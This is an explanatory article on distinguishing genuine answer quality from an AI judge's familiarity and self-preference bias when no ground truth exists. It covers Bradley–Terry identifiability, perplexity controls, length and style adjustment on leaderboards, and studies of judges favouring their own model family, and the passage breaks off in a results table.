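# Separating genuine quality from evaluator familiarity when no ground truth exists

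## What quality and familiarity mean, and why they are confused

Researchers and companies often use one language model to grade what another has written. They use the grades to compare models, choose among draft answers and train new models, because there is too much text for people to grade themselves. An answer may get a high grade because it is good, or because it resembles text that the grading model saw in training or would have written itself. An answer key settles whether the answer is good, but much of what people ask language models for, such as advice or explanations, has no key. In those cases, the same grades can result from either quality or familiarity.

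In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) put 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without seeing who wrote them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answer above 93.7% of the rival answers. This may have been justified, since the eight judges together ranked Terra's answers second overall, but the other seven placed them about two positions lower than Terra did. Judges also ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 positions closer to first than outside judges did, although that average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. The rankings alone cannot show who is right. A blinded review by physicians is still incomplete, so nobody can yet say whether Terra favoured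 its own kind of prose or identified better medical answers.

### How a model arrives at a grade

A model judge is a language model prompted with instructions $I$, a question $Q$ and one or more answers $R$ to grade. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, describe the two usual set-ups as scoring, $y = \mathrm{LLM}(I, Q, R)$, where the judge returns a number for one answer, and pairwise comparison, $y = \mathrm{LLM}(I, Q, R_1, R_2)$, where it picks one of two. They use pairwise comparison for most of their tests because context easily sways a judge that has to score an answer without a reference answer. Under an influential prompt, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints, the judge considers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and then names answer A, answer B or a tie. The prompt doesn't specify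 how to weight these criteria, so the weights have to come from the judge's training.

A reward model needs no such instructions. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that returns a single number, and train it on pairs of answers in which a person or a model judge has marked the better one. The number then serves to select answers or to steer the training of another model. The standard recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a strength $r$ and lets the chance that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ depend only on the difference between their strengths:

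$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two answers of equal strength have an even chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the stronger answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the strengths to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

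*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only differences in that number matter, and the pairs are independent, with no effect from who chooses. Real data often break these assumptions, and a judge that favours its own model family breaks the one about who chooses. The formula also doesn't guarantee that $r$ measures quality. It is the number that best accounts for the choices, so if the choosers prefer familiar prose, $r$ includes that preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy and recommends testing it on unseen pairs, among other checks, rather than reading its raw score as an absolute utility. However, unseen pairs from the same choosers contain the same bias, so accuracy on them will not reveal it. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*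 (2026), comparisons determine only an item's apparent quality, not how much of it comes from quality and how much from bias.

### Putting a number on familiarity

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It can do the same for text that somebody else wrote: at each point, one reads off the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The logarithm of that number is the token log-probability. Perplexity turns the average over a text of $N$ tokens into a single measure of surprise:

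$$\mathrm{PP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_t\right)$$

Suppose a patient asks how to take a tablet and the answer is "Take with food". Let each word be one token, and let the judge give the three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, their average is −1.39, and the perplexity is 4. This means the judge's average uncertainty per token was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. Now replace "food" with "scran", a Scots and northern English word for it, and suppose the judge gives that word a probability of 1/1000. The perplexity rises to 20, although the advice is the same.

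Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so a model trained on more Scots would assign lower perplexity to a Scots text. It is also only a partial measure of familiarity, because a familiar habit such as opening with the conclusion may barely change an average over several hundred tokens.

### Definitions that can come apart

Quality means how good an answer is by the standard the evaluators set out to apply, regardless of who wrote it or who grades it. Familiarity means how closely a text matches what the evaluator trained on or would produce. Because the two are defined independently, a text can have either without the other. For example, a fluent but wrong answer may be entirely predictable to the model that grades it.

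Bias is anything other than quality that affects a score. Self-preference is the bias in which a judge favours its own answers more than their quality warrants, and family preference is the same bias towards answers from related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) offers a reason to expect family preference, namely that models with a common architecture or training data may share an "evaluation lens".

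Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "beyond what their quality earns". An early study of model judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), reported that GPT-4 favoured itself with a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 with a 25% higher one. Both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the study had too little data to determine whether any of this was bias. Later work often measured bias as the gap between a judge's marks for its own answers and its marks for other models' answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) objects that an unbiased judge will also show this gap if it writes better answers.

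The definitions are hard to apply in three cases. The first is plain, well-ordered prose, which is easy to predict and easy to read, often for the same reasons. A judge that scores it higher may be right to do so. Credit for clarity is bias only when it exceeds what the clarity deserves, and perplexity does not measure how much that is. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that model judges scored low-perplexity text higher than human evaluators did, whether or not the judge had written it, and concluded that models prefer what is familiar to them. That conclusion holds if the human evaluators gave clarity the credit it deserved. If they skimmed and undervalued good organisation, some of the extra credit the models gave was correct.

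Whether a judge's preference for a house style is bias depends on the standard of quality, so there is no definite bias to measure until evaluators write that standard down. Suppose one company's models always open with the recommendation and follow it with short bullet points, and the company's judge likes this format. A clinician between patients may rightly like it too, while a student wants the reasoning set out in full. If the standard is usefulness at the bedside, the format is part of quality even if the judge also finds it familiar, but if the standard is accuracy alone, any credit for format is bias. Words like "helpful" do not settle which standard applies. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may read the word as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. In the medical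 study, the judges scored five criteria but then ranked the answers by "overall clinical judgment", which did not have to follow the scores, so it is unclear whether house style was supposed to count.

A correct answer can also be written in an unusual dialect, such as "Take with scran" instead of "Take with food". By a standard of medical correctness, the two are equally good, and marking the first one down is bias. If the standard includes being understood, the verdict depends on the patient, because a reader in Glasgow will understand "scran" and a reader in Texas may not. The judge's surprise depends on how often the word appeared in training text, not on who the patient is. Discounting all answers for predictability would therefore help the dialect speaker but underrate the clear writer.

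### What "no ground truth" can mean

People say that a task has no ground truth in three different situations. In the simplest, the truth exists but nobody has observed it. A recommended dose is either safe or unsafe, and for many of the 620 clinical questions, physicians could determine which by doing the missing review. Effort and money help here, and even a modest set of expert-checked answers gives an auditor something to compare a judge's ratings with.

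In other tasks, several ratings are equally defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the rating criteria have more than one valid interpretation, so a careful rater may find more than one rating reasonable. Raters may differ over whether a long answer is more helpful or whether a remark is toxic in a given culture. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* attributes this indeterminacy to ambiguity, where the instruction omits context the rater needs, and to vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" has no sharp definition.

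The usual way of collecting ratings hides all this, because it makes each rater pick a single option. Suppose ten raters label two comments as toxic or not toxic. For comment A, all ten find either label reasonable and split five to five when forced to choose. For comment B, five are sure it is toxic and five are sure it is not, so the forced labels show the same split. If raters could tick every label they found reasonable, "toxic" would get ten ticks for A and five for B. In the paper's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues proved that even when raters make no errors, forced choices reveal the underlying sets of reasonable answers only if the task offers a separate option for every such set, such as a "maybe" for raters who would accept both yes and no. *BayesJudge* (2026) similarly shows that a 60–40 split in forced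 choices is compatible both with no ties and with raters regarding 90% of cases as ties.

Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating judges against forced-choice ratings could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their own method selected from fuller ratings. Indeterminacy can also hide a judge's preference for familiar outputs. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of outputs, each with one from its own model family and one from a rival. Each side clearly wins 30 pairs, and the other 40 are toss-ups. If the judge settles every toss-up in favour of its family, the family wins 70–30 even though none of the 100 verdicts is wrong.

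In other cases there may be no stable preference to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues studied a dataset in which the same person had sometimes rated an identical exchange more than once. One annotator gave a "Hello" and its routine reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 44 cases in which such repeated scores were at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, where people answer without holding an opinion, and 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Four were measurement artifacts, such as careless reading, and one looked like a real preference that had not yet settled. Because the cases were chosen for their inconsistency, these proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are in general, and the researchers acknowledge that people usually have real preferences when differences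 in quality are clear. Real preferences tend to stay the same when a question is reworded or asked again later, and they predict what people go on to do. Where people have no such preferences, adding raters and averaging more carefully will make the score more precise, but it still will not represent anyone's preference.

### Author, quality, familiarity and score

A causal diagram makes the confusion precise. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second.

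```
            +--> Quality ------+
            |                  |
Author -----+                  +--> Score
            |                  |
            +--> Familiarity --+
```

The author is the model that wrote the answer. It affects both quality and familiarity, because some models write better answers than others and a judge finds some models' prose more predictable. The diagram has no direct arrow from author to score because the judge does not see names. Names may matter little anyway, because the judges' favour for their own answers fell by about 8% when Ansari and colleagues revealed the names.

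The treatment effect of familiarity is the difference it makes to the score when quality is held fixed. Let $S(f, q)$ be the score a judge gives an answer of familiarity $f$ and quality $q$. The effect of moving from low familiarity $f_0$ to high familiarity $f_1$ is then $S(f_1, q) - S(f_0, q)$. A text has only one level of familiarity to a given judge, so nobody can observe both terms for the same text. Comparing the family's answers with outsiders' answers doesn't solve this, because changing the author can also change quality. The author is a confounder, meaning that it influences both familiarity and the score, so a difference in scores can look like an effect of familiarity even when it isn't. Suppose a judge gives its family 8 on average and outsiders 6. The answers may deserve those scores, with familiarity adding nothing, or they may all deserve 6, with familiarity adding 2 to the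 family's scores.

If the question is instead whether authorship affects the score, quality and familiarity are both mediators, meaning that authorship affects the score through them, so holding quality fixed would remove part of the effect being studied. The diagram is also a simplification. Some answers by the same author are written more clearly than others, and clear writing raises both quality and predictability, so comparing two answers by the same author does not remove all the confounding.

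A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value under the stated assumptions. Bradley–Terry strengths are not identified. As the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains, adding the same constant to every strength leaves every choice probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can fix their overall level. Changing the design can sometimes identify a quantity when collecting more data cannot. For example, if a judge always sees answer A before answer B, the data reflect only the sum of its preference for A and its preference for whichever answer comes first. *BayesJudge* proves that showing the pair in both orders separates the two preferences, provided that the preference for the first answer is constant and is the judge's only bias. Familiarity cannot be separated this simply, because making an answer less familiar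 to a particular judge requires changing its text, not just its position.

An audit may ask how familiarity changes the score or how good the answers are, and answering one question does not settle the other. Suppose a judge gives its own family's answers an average of 8 and outsiders' answers a 6, and an auditor establishes that familiarity adds exactly 1 point to the family's average. Subtracting it leaves a gap of 1 point, which may reflect something other than quality, such as length. In the medical study, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, and longer answers may or may not be more useful. Suppose instead that physicians find the answers deserve 7 and 6. They would then know that the judge overrates its family by a point, but not whether familiarity is the cause. With two routine replies to "Hello", an auditor could learn exactly how much familiarity changes the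 score even though there might be no fact about which reply is better.

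## Why comparisons alone cannot separate quality from bias

To correct the scores of a judge suspected of rewarding length, analysts usually add a length term to the Bradley–Terry model, fit the enlarged model to the judge's verdicts, and subtract the estimated effect from the scores of long answers. Jian Xu and three colleagues prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the verdicts contain no information about how large such a bias term should be.

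### The proof

Xu and colleagues split the Bradley–Terry strength $r$ into two parts. Let $\theta_i$ be the quality of answer $i$, let $x_i$ be a feature that might sway the judge, such as length, and let $c$ be the amount the judge adds for each unit of that feature. The chance that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is then

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)\big)$$

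With $c = 0$ this is the ordinary model. Choose any number $\delta$, add $\delta x_i$ to the quality of every answer, and take $\delta$ off $c$:

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \delta x_i, \qquad c' = c - \delta$$

The bracket in the formula is the total $\theta + cx$ for answer $a$ minus the same total for answer $b$. With the new values, the total for any answer $i$ is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\theta_i' + c' x_i
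&= (\theta_i + \delta x_i) + (c - \delta)\,x_i \\
&= \theta_i + \delta x_i + c x_i - \delta x_i \\
&= \theta_i + c x_i
\end{aligned}
$$

The two terms in $\delta$ cancel, which leaves the original total. This happens for every answer, so the old and new values give every possible verdict the same probability, and no collection of verdicts can be evidence for one over the other. Comparisons determine only the apparent quality, $\phi_i = \theta_i + c x_i$, and only up to an additive constant, as in any Bradley–Terry model.

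Suppose a judge compares a long answer ($x = 1$) with a short one ($x = 0$) many times and picks the long one about 65% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.6 in apparent quality, and at least three accounts of the lead fit equally well:

| Account | Quality of long answer | Quality of short answer | Reward for length, $c$ | Lead of long answer | Long answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
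| The long answer is better | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 65% |
| They are equally good | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 65% |
| The short answer is better, but the judge rewards length | −0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 65% |

Setting $\delta = -1$ turns the first row into the last. If the last row is the true one, a judge indifferent to length would pick the short answer 60% of the time. Asking the judge another thousand times would only measure the 65% more precisely.

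Adding more answers does not solve the problem, even though 30 answers make 435 pairs and the model has only 31 unknowns. When the judge compares two long answers, the length terms cancel, so if length is its only bias, the verdicts show which answer is better. The same is true of two short answers. We can therefore use the verdicts to rank the long answers among themselves and the short answers among themselves, but not to rank long answers against short ones. Raising the quality of every long answer by the same amount and lowering $c$ to match would leave every probability unchanged.

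The proof applies to any feature $x$ that stays fixed for each answer, not just length. Xu and colleagues mention one example, whether the answer comes from the judge's own model family. If $x$ is 1 for the family's answers and 0 for all others, $c$ is the judge's preference for its own family. One judge's verdicts cannot show whether its family ranks high because its answers are better or because the judge favours them.

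An old mathematical result shows that if every item has its own free parameter, the effect of any fixed feature of the items cannot be estimated. Xu and colleagues say their theorem would not surprise a psychometrician. They object that people who correct for bias in model judges report the resulting coefficient as if they had measured it.

### What more data adds

Xu and colleagues also checked the result on real verdicts. Four open-weight models compared every pair, in both orders, in pools of 16 to 80 short answers. For each pool, they fixed $c$ at a series of values up to 1 above or below their estimate. At each value they refitted all the qualities and recorded the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the judge's verdicts are under the fitted model. They report it in nats, where a fall of 1 nat means the verdicts are 2.7 times less probable.

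In all 48 pools the log-likelihood changed by 0.0000 nats, even in the largest, which contained 6,320 comparisons, 26 times as many as the smallest. The algebra guarantees this result, so the check is not independent evidence for the theorem. An earlier version of the test changed $c$ without refitting the qualities, and the likelihood fell sharply. An analyst could easily mistake that fall for evidence about $c$, but it occurred only because the qualities were held fixed and could not compensate. The likelihood became informative when the researchers specified which answers were long and short versions of the same content. That design needs its own examination because someone has to produce those versions.

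### Why a prior still gives an estimate

Software fitted to these verdicts usually returns a value for $c$ all the same. It can do so because the analyst has added a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before any data arrive. Xu and colleagues use a common one, in which qualities scatter around zero regardless of $x$ and $c$ is probably not far from zero. Among all the combinations of $\theta$ and $c$ that fit the verdicts equally well, the prior picks the one it makes most plausible:

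$$\hat{c} = \frac{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, x)}{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + 1/\tau^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $\lambda$ sets how tightly the prior holds the qualities together, and $\tau$ sets how widely $c$ can vary around zero. In the two-answer example, the researchers' usual settings ($\lambda = 1$, $1/\tau^2 = 0.1$) give $\hat{c} = 0.5$. The long answer then leads by 0.1 in quality, and the other 0.5 of its lead counts as bias. With the same verdicts from the judge, a tighter prior on $c$ ($1/\tau^2 = 2$) gives $\hat{c} = 0.12$ and a quality lead of 0.48.

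The covariance in the numerator introduces the assumption that true quality is uncorrelated with length. The method counts any increase in apparent quality with length as bias, less some shrinkage. This is correct if the assumption holds, because only bias could then cause the increase. If longer answers are better on average, the method subtracts some of their true quality.

The margin of error can also mislead. With the usual settings and half the answers long, the formula's denominator implies a standard deviation for $c$ of about 1.3 with two answers and 0.36 with thirty, even with unlimited comparisons by the judge. The estimate looks more precise with thirty answers only because the analyst has applied the same assumption to more of them. That precision would be real if the lengths had been assigned at random, but when authors choose how much to write, it is real only if their choices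 are unrelated to quality.

### When the assumption helps and when it hurts

Xu and colleagues first tested the correction on data they had built to satisfy its assumption. They created sets of 30 overviews of the Moon, each with six statements drawn from a bank of true and false ones, and defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. In about half of the overviews, chosen almost independently of quality, they followed each statement with an authoritative-sounding clause that added no content. Five overviews in each set were entirely correct, and they counted how many of these ranked in the top five.

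With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the uncorrected ranking found 50% of them and the corrected one found 82%. Four other inexpensive judges gained between 20 and 27 percentage points, although only Llama and one of these had enough sets for a significance test to detect the gain. Most of the frontier judges found all five without correction. Correction can also make the ranking less accurate when there is little bias to remove. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred the plainer overviews, the share found fell from 93% to 87%.

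On existing datasets, where nobody had arranged for length to be irrelevant, the results were mixed:

| Dataset | Standard of quality | What the percentages measure | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor pairs | Human labels | Agreement with the label | 58% | 86% |
| LLMBar, Manual pairs | Human labels | Agreement with the label | 63% | 80% |
| LLMBar, Natural pairs | Human labels | Agreement with the label | 94% | 93% |
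| SummEval | Average of four human scores | Top summaries recovered | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar | Ranking by GPT-4 | Top two of seven answers recovered | 58% | 52% |

LLMBar tests whether a judge can tell which of two answers follows an instruction better. In its adversarial Neighbor and Manual pairs, the worse answer looks more attractive. Humans labelled the longer answer as better in 13% of the Neighbor pairs, while the judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose it in 40%. In the Natural pairs the two rates were almost equal (56% and 55%), so the judge's rate needed no correction.

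However, the LLMBar correction relied on the human labels. Xu and colleagues trained a regression to predict the label from the judge's preference and the differences in length and formatting, then tested it on pairs it had not seen. The improvement shows that length misled the judge on the adversarial pairs, but not that anyone could have discovered this from the judge's verdicts. Without the labels, an analyst would have had to rely on a prior.

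The researchers used only the prior for SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, and Nectar, a collection of ranked chatbot answers, and the correction made the results worse on both. In SummEval, people gave longer summaries higher scores, so removing the credit for length also removed credit that they thought was deserved. Nectar is weaker evidence of harm because its rankings came from GPT-4, which itself ranks detailed answers higher. The corrected ranking may have agreed less with GPT-4 because the correction removed a bias that GPT-4 shared.

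In simulations, the benefit of the correction shrank and eventually turned into harm as the researchers increased the correlation between quality and length. The correction became harmful above a correlation of 0.22 for a weakly biased judge ($c = 0.5$) and 0.60 for a strongly biased one ($c = 3$), since removing a large bias can make up for losing some information about quality. The threshold also rose with the number of answers, from 0.22 for 15 to 0.52 for 60. So no threshold holds in general, and an analyst could not check one without trusted quality labels, because the relevant correlation is between length and true quality. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest testing the correction on a small set of trusted labels before deciding whether to use it.

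### Length control and style control

Leaderboards correct for length and style by regression. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied the method to a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. They fit the log-odds that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $z$ as a sum of three terms:

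$$\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{models}} \;+\; \underbrace{c_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_z}_{\text{instruction}}$$

$\Delta L$ is the difference in length and $s$ is its standard deviation. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. The last term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. After fitting, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted win rates. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

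This regression can estimate $c_m$ because it gives each model one quality, plus an adjustment for the instruction, instead of giving every answer its own. A model's answers vary in length, so the regression can measure whether the longer ones win more often. That pattern isolates the effect of length only if the model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones after accounting for the instruction's difficulty. If a model writes more when it has more to say, the length term includes some of the effect of quality. Allowing each answer its own quality would make the likelihood flat again.

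An attack on the benchmark shows how this can go wrong. Someone can cut nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters and leave only the strong ones at full length. The shortened answers lose, and the regression attributes the losses to their length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They then added a mild penalty on $c_m$, so that the model term explains poor performance first, and the length-controlled rate fell to 12.2%. The penalty works like a prior on $c$ that determines how much of an ambiguous pattern is attributed to length.

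For ordinary answers, the length adjustment had clear benefits. GPT-4 Turbo's unadjusted win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed, and the adjustment narrowed that range to 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although a gain of that size could be chance (p = 0.07). The higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, rewarded length more than the voters did. This evidence came from outside the judge's own comparisons, and it cannot show that the voters gave length the right amount of credit.

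Visitors to Chatbot Arena put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style features to the site's Bradley–Terry regression. These measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each difference is divided by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. With this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most frontier models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Each model still has a single coefficient, so the method assumes that style does not track differences in quality among a model's own answers. That assumption might fail on reasoning problems, where Li and colleagues note that working step by step can make an answer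 both longer and better.

Such adjustments are now common, and their scope has grown:

- Chen, Chiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.
- Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. Its users tended to favour slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of thought. The adjustments together moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.
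- Researchers training a small Qwen model in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used the length control built into Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark that model judges score, to check that their method's advantage over rival ways of controlling length did not come from length itself.
- Arena, as Chatbot Arena now calls itself, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking went back to the ordinary model as its default in August 2025, because style had different effects there.

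In May 2026 Arena also began counting votes from ordinary chats that it interrupts with a comparison. These votes favoured models from the same organisation as the one already in the conversation, so Arena added a term to correct for this advantage. The advantage resembles family preference, with people as the judges. The term treats the whole advantage as bias, although a related model may also be better at continuing the conversation.

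The most thorough test of whether adjustment improves a ranking comes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard that the French government runs with style control on by default. In July 2026, turning the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from the site and found that the size of each style feature's effect depended on which other features they included. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only style feature, 19% when they added other formatting, and 11% when they also added length and language.

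They then compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks that do not use votes. The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less with all seven than the raw ranking did. Its correlation with the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 0.703, compared with 0.717 for the raw ranking. All the differences were within the margin of error, and capability is only part of what makes an answer good. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think the adjusted ranking is more accurate, and no firm reason to think it is less accurate.

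### The case for adjusting anyway

Defenders of adjustment can reply that leaving out the length term is also an assumption. It sets $c$ to zero, which treats every vote won through length as a sign of quality. If that is wrong, more votes will not correct the ranking. An analyst has to assume something about $c$, and stating the assumption in a formula at least lets others criticize it. Adjustment also gives developers less reason to pad responses, which matters once they compete for places on a leaderboard.

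The reply justifies making an adjustment, but not presenting the result as quality with the bias removed. Zilinskas and colleagues call adjustment a defensible design choice and recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side, so that readers can see which positions depend on the adjustment. Analysts can also make weaker assumptions and still reach a conclusion. In the two-answer example, if they assume only that $c$ lies between 0 and 0.4, the long answer is still better by between 0.2 and 0.6. How far this carries over to familiarity again depends on the correlation between quality and familiarity, which is unlikely to be zero because clear writing tends to be both better and easier to predict.

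### Why swapping the order works for position

Position bias needs no assumption about quality. Suppose the judge adds a constant $\kappa$ to whichever answer it sees first. The log-odds that it picks the first answer are then

$$\phi_a - \phi_b + \kappa \quad (a \text{ first}), \qquad \phi_b - \phi_a + \kappa \quad (b \text{ first})$$

Adding the two expressions cancels the apparent-quality terms and leaves $2\kappa$. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the position term and leaves $2(\phi_a - \phi_b)$. If $a$ wins 73% of the time when it comes first, and $b$ wins 45% when it comes first, the log-odds are 1.0 and −0.2, so $\kappa$ is 0.4 and $a$ leads by 0.6 in apparent quality.

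Swapping removes position bias because position is a property of the comparison, so the same answer can appear both first and second with nothing else changed. It can't remove length bias, because an answer has the same length in either position. If $a$ is the long answer from the earlier example, swapping has removed the position bias and left the lead of 0.6, which either quality or length could explain. The five judges that gained most from correction in the Moon test show the same limit. Taking a majority vote over both orders, the standard remedy for position bias, left the share of correct overviews they found unchanged at 61%.

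## Controlling for perplexity

If a judge prefers its own answers because they are familiar, that preference should disappear when it compares answers that it finds equally predictable. To check this, an auditor computes each answer's perplexity to the judge, then groups together pairs of answers with similar differences in perplexity. If the judge still picks its own answers more often than other models' answers within a group, predictability does not explain all of its preference.

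A regression can do the same job as grouping:

$$\text{log-odds that } a \text{ beats } b = \beta\,(o_a - o_b) + \gamma\,(\ell_a - \ell_b)$$

Here $o$ is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and $\ell$ is the answer's average log-probability per token, which is the negative of its log perplexity. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the reward for predictability, and $\beta$ is the self-preference that remains after controlling for predictability.

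The equation has no term for quality. For a given judge, perplexity is a fixed feature of an answer, just as length is. By the theorem of Xu and colleagues, the judge's verdicts therefore cannot determine $\beta$ or $\gamma$ without an assumption about quality. The auditor has to assume that quality is unrelated to authorship and predictability, or measure it without relying on the judge's verdicts.

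### The test on Chatbot Arena

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) found in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rated probable sentences higher than human raters did, and suggested that this might explain why models favour their own answers. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) called the tendency "familiarity bias" in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*. Koki Wataoka, Tsubasa Takahashi and Ryokan Ri then directly tested whether it explains self-preference in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

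They took 33,000 Chatbot Arena dialogues, each with two models' answers and a visitor's vote, and had eight of the models judge the pairs in both orders. They measured bias as how often a judge agreed with voters who preferred its own answer, minus how often it agreed with voters who preferred the rival's. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them (0.945). They preferred the rival's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 (0.425). The difference, 0.520, was the largest of the eight. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also had clearly positive scores, and three of the weaker models had negative ones.

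An unbiased judge can score high on this measure if its own answers are usually better and voters sometimes make mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 950 of 1,000 pairs and voters choose wrongly in 8% of them. Voters then prefer GPT-4's answer 878 times, which matches the 88% in the data, and the rival's 122 times. A judge that is always right agrees with the voters in 874 of the 878 pairs and 46 of the 122, so its score is 0.62. The 0.520 may still reflect bias, but it does not show how much.

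Wataoka and colleagues computed the difference in perplexity between the two answers in each pair, grouped the pairs by that difference, and recorded how often the judge and the voters chose the first answer in each group. Four of the six judges they could test (the two Vicuna models, Koala and oasst-pythia) favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than voters did. When the researchers separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not, the results for these four judges were similar in both sets at equal perplexity differences. The researchers concluded that self-preference arises because a model's own text is predictable to it.

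The perplexity test excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because their token probabilities were unavailable, so it did not cover the judge with the highest bias score. The researchers added several Llama models, which also favored predictable answers more than human voters did. But the dataset had no human votes on these models' answers, so the researchers could not test whether the models favored their own. Only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B had both a clear self-preference and available perplexities.

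Oasst-pythia does not fit the explanation well. Its own answers were more predictable to it than other models' answers, and it favored predictable answers more than voters did, yet its bias score was negative. The same flaw in the measure may have lowered the score, since an accurate judge whose own answers are usually worse will score below zero.

### What later studies found

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the explanation on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Their judges decided whether each answer met the items on a checklist, or rubric, rather than comparing answers. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the items were tests that the code had to pass. For IFEval, they were instructions such as avoiding commas. The researchers divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures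 by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failed tests but only 1.9% of unrelated models' failed tests, a ratio of 20. Part of this gap may be because strong models make subtler mistakes. When the researchers grouped the code by how hard it was to judge, GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group but above 7 in every other group.

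To control for familiarity, Pombal and colleagues divided all the answers into quarters by their perplexity to each judge. This was possible for the nine judges with open weights. In the most predictable quarter, the results differed by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Source of the correct verdict | Self-preference ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Running the code | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
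| HealthBench (medical chat) | Majority vote of five judges | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| IFEval | Checking by program | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

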